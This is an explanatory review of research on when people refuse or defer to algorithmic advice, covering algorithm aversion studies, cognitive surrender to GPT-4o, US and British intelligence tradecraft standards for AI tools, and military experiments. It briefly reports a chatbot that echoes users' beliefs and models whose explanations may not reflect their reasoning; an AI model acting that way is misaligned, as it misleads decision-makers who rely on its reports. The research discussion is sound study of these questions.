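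In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen a model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, although choosing it would have earned them more. This held even for those who had watched the model beat them. Across the studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, and 83% of them saw the model do better. In two of the studies, people ranked American states by their number of air passengers, and the human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

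Seeing mistakes lowered people's confidence in themselves less than it lowered their confidence in the admissions model. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

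These groups all had the same description of the model, so not understanding it can't explain the difference between them. Fear of blame can't explain it either, since nobody was going to question the participants about their choice. Wounded pride also seems an unlikely explanation, because the effect appeared in a study where the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

Some of the disappointment came from expecting too much. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They were just as unrealistic about themselves, expecting to get about 17 right when people actually got about 2. Watching either forecaster lowered these guesses, but only watching the model changed which one people bet on.

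This complicates the case for showing the working. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people might prefer a transparent algorithm because they feel more comfortable with it, or might avoid it because they can see that it will err. An honest account of the convoy forecast would mention that the system has had no imagery of the southern road for a week. The officer could then lose confidence in the system, as they might after a missed forecast, even though a less transparent system might have the same gap.

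### The exception to the rule

People can believe that a model is better on average and still refuse to use it in a particular case. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with the model on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (they are much better). On average, participants making forecasts about students rated the model better at weighing information consistently (2.33), but themselves better at detecting exceptions (3.55) and treating each student individually (3.60).

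The advantage disappeared for the states. The averages for detecting exceptions were 3.02 and 2.98, almost exactly in the middle. It seems that people claim to be especially good at detecting exceptions when they judge other people, but not when they judge airports. The convoy falls in between, because the forecast is partly about a bridge and partly about what an enemy commander will decide.

If this belief causes refusals, people should accept a model more readily when they can overrule it. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking 288 people to forecast high-school students' scores on a mathematics test. They told participants in advance that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model's. When they could overrule any ten of its twenty forecasts, 73% chose the model's,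 and when they could adjust every forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% did.

A later experiment with 816 people varied how large a change they could make. When they could make no changes, 47% chose the model. That share rose to 71% with a limit of either ten or five percentiles, and to 68% with a limit of two.

A belief in exceptions doesn't easily explain the last figure. Someone who thinks the model's forecast for a particular student is far off gains almost nothing from being able to move it by two percentiles. People moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the result more than they wanted to correct it. In a further experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and didn't lose confidence in the model when it erred.

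An officer can't adjust a company's move by two percentiles, but she can follow a recommendation in part. She could put the company on an hour's notice, or send one platoon to the road and keep the rest in the town. If the experiments are a guide, that freedom would make her more willing to use the forecast, even without an explanation. It might also be more useful to her than it was to the participants, who had no information that the model lacked. She may know about a new enemy commander who is missing from the system's data, and so could be right to think her case is an exception.

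### Fear of blame

Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Shaffer and others (2013), who found that people judge doctors more harshly for seeking help with a diagnosis from a computer than from another person. If patients think less of doctors for consulting software, doctors have a reason to avoid it even when they trust it.

But this is evidence of how observers react, not of how the doctor chooses. A proper test would give the same people the same recommendation twice, once when a superior will examine the decision and once when nobody will, and count how many change their answer. The betting experiments are only indirect evidence. Their participants were accountable to nobody, and many still avoided the model, so aversion doesn't require fear of blame. But a participant who chose badly lost only a few dollars. Such experiments could not detect a motive that becomes strong only when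 there are deaths to explain, so they probably understate how much fear of blame matters in an army.

Fear of blame can also make people follow the machine. If the headquarters keeps a log, and the officer ignored a logged forecast of 0.8 on the night the convoy got through, investigators will ask her why. Following the system may then be safer for her career, whatever she thinks of the forecast. Whether she fears blame more for following the forecast or for ignoring it probably depends on what investigators will be able to see. If she moves the company, everyone can see that the town is unguarded, but if she ignores the warning and there is no log, nobody outside the headquarters may ever learn of it.

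An officer who fears blame wants a different kind of explanation from an officer who is puzzled. She needs a good justification to show an inquiry, whether or not it describes how the network reached its forecast. So she may ask for an explanation even when she privately has no doubts about the decision.

### When people prefer the machine

None of this means that people generally distrust advice they can't see into. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, gave them a piece of advice, and let them revise. Everyone doing the same task received the same advice, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The measure was the weight that people gave to the advice:

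weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the officer first puts the probability of a convoy at 0.2, reads the forecast of 0.8, and settles on 0.5, she has moved halfway, so her weight on advice is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The weight is zero if she ignores the advice and one if she adopts it completely.

| Task | Advice labelled as coming from people | Same advice labelled as coming from an algorithm |
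|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The chart position of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one person would like another as a date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with advice from one other person | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues call this preference *algorithm appreciation*. They described the dating experiment to 119 researchers in their field and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice. Another group of participants could choose to get advice on the photograph from an algorithm or from another participant, and 39 out of 52 chose the algorithm.

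These participants knew almost nothing about the algorithm. In the song task, they were told only "An algorithm estimated", followed by a number. So a lack of explanation is not enough to make people refuse advice, at least when they are guessing a stranger's weight for a chance at a $10 prize.

The conflict with the research on aversion is smaller than it looks. Logg and colleagues note that in the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model's results chose it more often than they chose themselves. Later writers cited those experiments as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, although the finding was about how people react after seeing one err. The 2016 follow-up fits this explanation less well, because only 32% accepted the unadjustable model in its first experiment, although nobody had seen it err. But those participants had read the model's average error beforehand, which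 may have much the same effect as seeing its mistakes.

The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of someone else's, which suggests that some apparent distrust of machines is confidence in oneself. Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Because this comparison is between two kinds of people, it doesn't show whether the professionals objected to algorithms in particular or to taking advice from anyone.

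### Cognitive surrender

Unlike a statistical formula, a language model can give a reason with every answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do with such answers. They use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own intuition and deliberation. This overlaps with automation bias, but they mean something broader, in which people stop reasoning about the question altogether.

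In one study, people tried to solve seven short puzzles, each with an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale in both cases.

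People opened the chat on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed the model's right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, compared with 71.0% for those with the chat window when the model was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the model also made people more confident (77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

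Shaw and Nave found that people's confidence didn't fall significantly as they faced more wrong answers, so most of them probably didn't notice the errors. Yet Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* presented this work to a military readership in March 2026 as showing that people rely on an AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong. Failing to notice errors is a worse problem for anyone relying on the user to catch them, because a person who knows that an answer is wrong can at least say so.

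Every answer came with a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether people would have deferred less to a bare number. The people who followed the model had also chosen to ask it. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the model once or never, and they reported less trust in AI than the others. They may be the closest thing in these experiments to people who refuse a model's advice, but they also scored higher on a questionnaire about liking effortful thought, so perhaps some of them just enjoy puzzles.

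The third experiment, with 450 people, comes close to the conditions that put people off the admissions model. Half the participants earned twenty cents and a lottery entry for each right answer. They learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right, so anyone who had copied a wrong answer from the model found out. These participants became more selective, although the 2015 results might suggest that they would abandon the model. They rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback, and followed 92.2% of its right ones, compared with 87.6%.

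The most likely explanation is that people can check a puzzle answer. Someone who doubts that the ball costs ten cents can add up the prices and see that they come to $1.20. But no one can check a forecast about a student until the result is in, so people who lost faith in the admissions model could only keep it or drop it, not reject just its bad forecasts. Even with feedback and money, though, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it more than half the time.

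Conversation may add to the problem. Defense One also describes a February 2026 paper from Princeton, which found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour had much the same effect on people as evidence selected to confirm their beliefs, making them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. If an officer already expects a convoy and types "is the enemy using the northern road?", the chatbot may repeat her opinion and add reasons for it.

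### What tips people towards refusal or deference

Across these experiments, people were more likely to reject the machine's advice when they had seen it err, when they had to accept its output whole, and when the alternative was their own judgment rather than a stranger's opinion. Experience in the field and the feeling that they couldn't follow the method also made them warier. They deferred more readily when they could adjust the output even slightly, or when they had asked for the answer themselves and received it in fluent prose.

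Both sets of conditions can easily occur in the same headquarters. Late in the evening, an experienced officer who remembers last week's false alarm gets a system alert and has to approve or reject the movement order. She is likely to refuse, and a decent explanation probably wouldn't change that. Four hours later, her tired colleague, who has never seen the language model make a mistake, asks it what he should do about the northern road and gets an answer with three tidy reasons. Both exchanges concern the same forecast, but the one that included an explanation gets less scrutiny.

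It is uncertain how much of her refusal was due to the missing explanation, because each of these experiments changed only one or two of the four causes. A better experiment would give officers the same forecast and vary whether the method is described, whether a past mistake is visible, whether a review will follow, and whether they can send only a platoon, testing all sixteen combinations. If the description made a difference only when a review was coming, the officers probably wanted something to show the inquiry.

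## The rule that intelligence analysts show their working

In the United States, a directive requires intelligence analysts to set out their sources, assumptions and doubts in the assessments they send to decision-makers. Britain has similar standards. Officials wrote these rules for human analysts, years before language models could draft assessments.

Analysts need such rules because their readers usually can't check an assessment against the world. *AI and expertise*, a 2026 article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or look at an enemy's missiles, so they delegate both the observation and the interpretation to others. The duty officer can't see the depot either. She depended on her intelligence sergeant before she had any software,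 and now she delegates to the software too. It is reasonable to ask whether the rules for the sergeant would also work for the machine.

### Rules written after a failure

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but nobody found stockpiles after the invasion. A research note from the National Intelligence University lists the estimate among several that expressed confidence without explaining it. The agencies had struggled with this problem for decades. In January 1976, one of them experimented with printing percentages beside its judgments in two of its main report series.

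Congress responded in 2004 with a law that required regular checks on analysts' tradecraft, meaning how they source, argue and qualify their judgments. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The present version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. *Analytic Standards* requires analysis to be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine tradecraft standards. Each agency must review its products against them and train its analysts in them every year.

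McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, works out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine standards. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote the paper at Harvard's Belfer Center. He sets criteria but doesn't report test results. The same method works for the other seven standards.

### Where the information came from

The first tradecraft standard requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and to describe whatever affects their quality, such as the age of the information, the source's motives, or the chance that an enemy planted it. This guards against weak sources looking strong in print. The 2002 estimate's claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories depended largely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted making up his story.

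ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source, so that readers can retrieve the document. The note should cite the most original source, since three reports that repeat one informant can look like three confirmations. ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement about the sources as a whole. For the convoy, the statement might read:

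> This judgment depends mainly on Tuesday's drone imagery, which is reliable. Both patrol reports about the bridge trace back to the same farmer, who has been wrong before. There is no reporting from the southern road.

The directive also makes an exception for crises and for military units short of time. In those cases, analysts may send out an assessment without its full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within thirty days. The officer has 48 hours, so her human analysts could give her a forecast with no endnotes and still be following the rules.

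A language model that retrieves documents can produce the endnotes. McMahon would also require it to put quotation marks around anything it copies word for word, and to cite sources so that an analyst can open the original and recreate the finding. Developers have made this easier since 2024 by giving models tools to search a document store, open files and quote from them. But some of what a model writes comes from its training, which it can't cite in an endnote. It also can't describe the farmer's record unless somebody has put that record in a file, and the sergeant may be relying on memory.

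McMahon points out that the word "methodologies" in the first standard is broad enough to cover a note on what part an AI tool played. But analysts may not know whether AI played a part. If software translated the intercepts and other software chose which ones reached the sergeant, he could sincerely report that he had used no AI. Officials have addressed part of this problem. Federal News Network reported that ODNI issued a standard, signed on 2 December 2024, on how analysts must cite public and commercial information, including services that run on AI.

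### How likely and how sure

The second standard is about uncertainty. Readers can attach very different numbers to a word like "likely", so ODNI prescribes two sets of terms and gives each term a probability range. Britain's version comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post the government created after Lord Butler's 2004 review of its intelligence on Iraq.

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
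|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The convoy forecast of 0.8 falls on the boundary between two ranges on the American scale, so one analyst could tell the officer that a convoy is "likely" and another that it is "very likely". On the British scale, which has gaps between its ranges, 0.8 is "highly likely". The words can also mislead someone who has to act on them, which is a bigger problem. Given the harms assumed earlier, moving the company is the better choice whenever the probability of a convoy is above 20%. An American analyst would call anything from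 20 to 45% "unlikely", and an officer who heard only that word would probably stay in the town when she ought to move.

ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood refers to the event, and confidence refers to the evidence and logic behind the judgment. "We have high confidence that a convoy is unlikely" makes the reader work out which is which. "A convoy is likely. Our confidence is low, because we have no imagery of the southern road" is clear and shows the officer what to look for.

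Analysts may not follow the scale in practice. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, claims to have written and edited thousands of assessments and says that only a tiny percentage used the scale, though this is one person's recollection.

A language model can pick the right term from the list and state its confidence in a separate sentence. But readers have to check its track record, not its wording, to learn whether the events it calls "likely" happen between 55 and 80% of the time.

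### Facts, assumptions and rival explanations

The third standard requires analysts to separate the information they have from what they assume and what they conclude. Otherwise, later reports can repeat an analyst's guess as fact. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team following a suspected spy saw the suspect run red lights, drive the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the side of the road. If the tool reports only that the suspect drove "evasively", it has replaced three observations with an interpretation, and a reader can no longer consider whether the driver was lost or drunk.

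McMahon would have the tool's output list what the team saw, then state that such driving may indicate an attempt to shake off surveillance, and cite a source for that claim. Users can request this format in a prompt, and current models can follow it well. It is harder to know whether the conclusion really depends on a statement labelled as an assumption.

His next criterion provides a way to check. If a later report establishes that the driver wasn't the suspect, the tool should revise its conclusion. If it doesn't, the conclusion didn't depend on what the tool had claimed. The test works like switching off the inputs to the forecasting network, and an analyst can run it without trusting the model's account of its own reasoning.

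The fourth standard requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, especially when uncertainty is high or when an unlikely event would do great harm. The standard is meant to prevent surprise, which often comes from settling early on one explanation. McMahon would require a tool to state the assumptions behind each alternative and explain why that alternative was less persuasive than the main judgment.

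Language models can generate alternatives very easily, but *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), a research note in the CIA's journal, warns that they produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. A sergeant who thinks of two alternatives has usually discarded some silly ones first, whereas a model asked for ten will supply ten, and someone then has to decide which are worth checking with a drone.

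The remaining five standards are shorter.

| Standard | Failure it guards against | Difficulty for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the reader | A correct report that helps with no decision | The model has only what people have typed or filed about the decision |
| Clear and logical argument | A muddled message, or contrary evidence left out | The prose is clear even when the argument is bad |
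| Explaining changes of view | A reversal that readers don't notice | The same question may get a different answer tomorrow, with no mention of today's |
| Accuracy | Vagueness that protects the analyst from being wrong | Nothing in the text shows whether a forecast will come true |
| Effective visual information | A pattern in space or time that gets lost in prose | A polished map can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports |

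A model can therefore produce something that looks right under most of the nine headings. McMahon thinks AI tools "may well be able" to meet the two he examined. But the standards mostly require three kinds of account: provenance, a justification and a statement of confidence. Analysts are also supposed to be aware of their own reasoning and explain what changed their minds, but a reviewer with a finished assessment cannot check whether the argument in it is the one that convinced its writer, so a sergeant who starts with a hunch and later finds good evidence for it can pass the review.

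McMahon wants more from a machine. He would have the agencies adopt principles from the US standards institute NIST, one of which is that an explanation must correctly reflect how the system produced its output. This faithfulness requirement is stricter than anything a reviewer could enforce against the sergeant. The difference is partly justified, because the sergeant's colleagues have worked with him for years and know roughly when to discount what he says, and because he can lose his job. Still, holding a machine to the same standard as the analyst is a different policy from requiring it to explain itself faithfully.

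### Who answers for the assessment

McMahon's main recommendation is to add a requirement to Directive 203 that analysts who use generative AI rely on their own independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The analyst would remain accountable, and it would matter less whether the tool's output could be explained. The weak point is the requirement that the judgment be independent. McMahon expects it to get harder to separate a tool's suggestions from an analyst's own thinking, and he cites research in which office workers let AI's judgment replace their own. The sergeant may be able to defend the forecast fluently because he read the model's explanation of it that morning.

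Sean Corbett, a former senior military intelligence officer, said in a 2023 podcast from Janes, a company that sells open-source intelligence, that analysts have to be able to show their working, and "that's never going to change because somebody has to be accountable". His co-host, Harry Kemsley, replied that "never" was a strong word and that tradecraft might one day go into a black box. Their guest, Keith Dear, added that explainable AI would first require explainable humans. Corbett gave some ground but still expected little change, partly because the agencies move slowly.

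He also thought that how much trust an AI deserves depends on what people will do with its output. If an algorithm recommends dropping a bomb, he wanted a person to judge whether the attack would be lawful and proportionate. He was more relaxed about algorithms that only support a judgment. The convoy forecast falls between the two, because it only informs the officer, but acting on it could leave a town unguarded.

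Corbett's description of his own work in a later Janes episode, *Knowledge to understanding and how to get there*, complicates his position. He said he sometimes "just know[s] stuff". He sees an item on television and can tell what it means because of thousands of things he has read and could never trace. When somebody tells him to do his homework, he finds it "very difficult indeed", and the research takes him a long time.

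Corbett may still be right that analysts must show their working, since he does the research in the end and a reader can check what he finds. But he reaches his conclusion before he does the research, so the working he hands over is a justification assembled afterwards. Some people object to language models because their explanations come after the fact, and here an experienced analyst describes doing the same. The remaining difference is that Corbett may change his mind if the research goes against his conclusion, and his colleagues can ask him whether it did.

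In the same conversation, Kemsley said the question governments ask him most often is "What are your sources?" He thought this was partly cultural, a reluctance to rely on anything whose origin and analytical path they don't know. But the question is literally about where the information came from, not how analysts reasoned from it. Customers may ask it because sources are the part of an assessment they can check fastest. They may also ask because a respectable list reassures them, which it could do whether or not it supports the conclusion.

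### What British researchers advise

For *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), researchers at Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, interviewed analysts and watched them work with old systems and new AI. They found that analysts compare a system's answer with answers from elsewhere, and so learn about the system as well as the world. If the system doesn't show how it got its answer, analysts trust it less and the whole process slows down. Dstl estimates that AI may cut the time needed for a decision from weeks to minutes, but people then lose some of the time saved working out why the AI gave its answer. A comparison of AI with human analysts that counts only the time until the forecast appears will therefore overstate the AI's advantage.

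Dstl treats the analyst's side as complicated too. Experts such as firefighters often recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one and imagine what would happen if they responded the same way, without comparing options or assigning probabilities. They can't easily put this knowledge into words. Dstl observes that AI can support structured methods more easily than intuition, and warns against teaching analysts so much about their own biases that they stop trusting hard-earned insight. A strict rule about showing the working could do the same damage if it led Corbett to drop every judgment he couldn't document by the deadline.

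Dstl's guide has little on how to brief the people who receive the assessment. British intelligence bodies commissioned a report on that subject, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from CETaS, the security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. CETaS recommended presenting technical information in layers. The assessment itself should make sense to a minister with no technical background, and details of how the AI performs and where it fails should be available to anyone who asks. This seems sensible, provided that readers know what to ask for. An officer who has never heard of a gap in the southern imagery won't know to ask about it, so a limitation that could change her decision should appear in the assessment itself.

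CETaS also wanted a formal programme to accredit AI systems before analysts use them. Accreditation would show an officer that somebody has tested the system, but unlike an endnote, it would not explain a particular prediction, such as a convoy tonight.

### Saving the reasoning as data

The American standards have changed less than the tools. ODNI's directive on artificial intelligence, signed in January 2025, refers the problem of analytic bias back to Directive 203. An opinion essay of May 2026 in The Cipher Brief argues that the tradecraft standards suit an age of scarce, secret information and long written reports, and that analysts risk following them just for show. It proposes extending the standards to cover the data that went into an AI tool, the reasons for choosing a particular model, and the prompts. A record of prompts could be very useful. If the sergeant typed "list the signs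 that a convoy is coming north", a reviewer would see at once why the reply was so one-sided.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who build intelligence programmes with AI, goes much further. It argues that a finished report leaves out most of what is valuable, including the alternatives an analyst considered and how much weight they gave each source. It proposes saving those judgments as structured data when the analyst makes them, and letting customers search the record. For the convoy, one entry might give the farmer's reliability, the weight of his report, the alternatives and the probability, with the time and the sergeant's name.

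Nobody may revise an entry later, so the agency can score it once the outcome is known. The proposed measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the sergeant says 0.8 and the convoy comes, he scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't come, he scores 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who says 0.5 every time will always score 0.25. An analyst whose 0.8 forecasts come true eight times in ten will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on them.

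With enough entries, the agency could look for the cause of the errors as well as their size. It might find that the sergeant's forecasts do badly only when he relies on the farmer. This pattern would be very hard to find in a pile of finished reports.

The authors say that the record doesn't make anyone more accurate by itself, but makes it possible to measure accuracy and diagnose mistakes. They also say they have yet to prove the approach over a long period, and they make their living selling it. They leave the judgments to people because, they argue, no one can rely on a model to report accurately why it reached a conclusion.

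That argument assumes that people's accounts are better. Corbett's description of his homework suggests that an analyst might fill in the weights to fit a conclusion he already had, and the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth suggest that he wouldn't notice. The scoring would still work, because the agency can test whether forecasts that give the farmer a high weight turn out badly, whatever the sergeant was thinking. It could test a model's recorded weights the same way, so the case for keeping models out of this part of the work is weaker than presented.

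### Whether it makes analysts more accurate

McMahon notes that following tradecraft standards is not the same as performing well, a distinction he credits to the researcher Welton Chang. The agencies adopted the standards because of a famous failure, not because trials had shown that they work. Researchers have since tested one technique that analysts use to meet the fourth standard.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH). An analyst using it lists every plausible explanation, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one. The analyst tries to reject explanations, and so favours the one with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

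| Evidence | A convoy is coming | It is the harvest | It is a ruse to empty the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 fuel trucks at the depot | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The trucks stay overnight | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The bridge has reopened | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Radio traffic is up by half | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The table rules out the harvest and shows that none of the sergeant's evidence distinguishes a convoy from a ruse, which he might have missed. He could now ask for a closer look to see whether the trucks are full. But the table also makes the two explanations look equally likely, and they may not be, because ACH has no column for how common each one is to begin with. If real convoys have outnumbered ruses by nine to one on this border, and the evidence would look the same either way, the probability of a convoy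 is 0.9 and that of a ruse is 0.1.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem with a known statistical answer. The analysts trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps. There was mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Whitesmith's *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2020) likewise found no sign that ACH protected people from confirmation bias or from being swayed by the order in which information arrived.

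*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts using ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly worse at estimating probabilities than colleagues who used no particular method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to one, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by more than half. But an average of many people's estimates has no line of reasoning behind it that anyone could show the officer.

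These experiments count against ACH more than against showing the work in general. They tested a method for reaching conclusions, using exercises much tidier than a situation at a border at night. A reader might still learn something from the table even if filling it in didn't help the analyst.

Research on accountability distinguishes between having to defend how you reached a judgment (process accountability) and having to be right (outcome accountability). The tradecraft standards are mostly about process. In earlier laboratory work, researchers tended to favour process accountability and warned that people who answer only for results make worse judgments. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang and four colleagues tested this over ten months with more than a thousand people forecasting world events. They randomly assigned the forecasters to answer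 for their process, their outcomes, both or neither.

Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who weren't. But those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. If the officer cares only about tonight's forecast, she may do better with a sergeant who knows he will be judged on his accuracy than with one who knows he will be judged on how he documents his work.

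Accountability for process instead led forecasters to share what they knew more effectively, which made other people who saw their work more accurate. Forecasters who had to answer for both process and outcomes were more accurate than those who answered only for process, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for outcomes. Helping readers is a side effect in a forecasting contest, but it is the purpose of an intelligence assessment, and the officer may know something about the northern road that the sergeant doesn't.

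## Commanders and officials faced with a machine recommendation

In several exercises and experiments, soldiers or people standing in for decision-makers have received advice from a machine. Most of the experiments varied who gave the advice or how well tested the adviser was. Only one, which used Israeli military personnel, varied how much participants saw of the basis for the advice.

### A blockade of Taiwan

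For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) brought together technology and regional experts at the Carnegie Endowment to consider how AI would affect decisions in Washington if China blockaded Taiwan. They presented the group with a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose courses of military action and explain the likely consequences of each.

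The experts didn't reject the assistant, but they immediately wanted to know more about the system behind it. They needed to understand the reasons for its recommendations before they could have any confidence in them, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts. The AI's advice became one more opinion that the group had to be convinced of. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow decisions down, partly because people have to weigh and authenticate everything it produces.

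The assistant already provided some justification, since it could list the consequences of each option. That didn't satisfy the group, who wanted to know about the assistant itself as well as its recommendations. They had some reason to ask, because, as Chivvis and Kavanagh point out, an assistant built by the Department of Defense might recommend different actions from one built elsewhere in the government, and a list of consequences wouldn't reveal that.

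The participants were experts, not leaders handling a real blockade, and people who study technology are probably more likely than most to ask how a system works. The assistant didn't exist, so nobody could answer their questions, and we don't know what answer would have satisfied them. There was also no second group that faced the same crisis without an AI. An exercise like this can show what people ask, but it can't measure how often they would refuse to act or whether their questions would lead to better decisions. The discussion also raised the opposite danger, that people would defer to the AI too readily. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that an analyst might not dare to contradict it.

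### Israeli soldiers and a copied targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that militaries use in targeting, and published their results as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference. The study found no automation bias.

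This is the best evidence so far that soldiers hesitate to follow unexplained machine advice, and that an explanation can change their minds. It's less clear why the explanation had that effect. More detail about a target is also more evidence that the target is real, so participants may have responded to that evidence without understanding how the system worked. They were also comparing the system with human officers, whose reasoning they couldn't see either.

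A greater willingness to approve strikes is an improvement only if the strikes are justified. According to the abstract, the explanations led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, which is encouraging. But a persuasive explanation for a mistaken target could lead a commander to approve a deadly strike that he would have rejected without an explanation. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

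### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

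In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. They randomly chose whether the recommendation would be right.

People changed their answers about 23% of the time. The predicted rate after advice from an AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

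The curve measures reliance, though, which isn't always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing at random would average 2.5. It is sensible for people who can barely do a task to take advice from someone trained for it, so some of what looks like automation bias here may be reasonable reliance.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

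| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer after advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Changed answer after advice from an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Predicted rate of following an AI's wrong advice in easier rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |

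The cadets were better at the task, so they had more reason to keep their first answers. But the last row adjusts for practice scores, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains this, but they can't prove it, partly because the cadets took the test three years after the public did.

In the same study, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, against 45.1% for the public. The study concludes that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. These figures are probably a poor guide to how often soldiers refuse.

 

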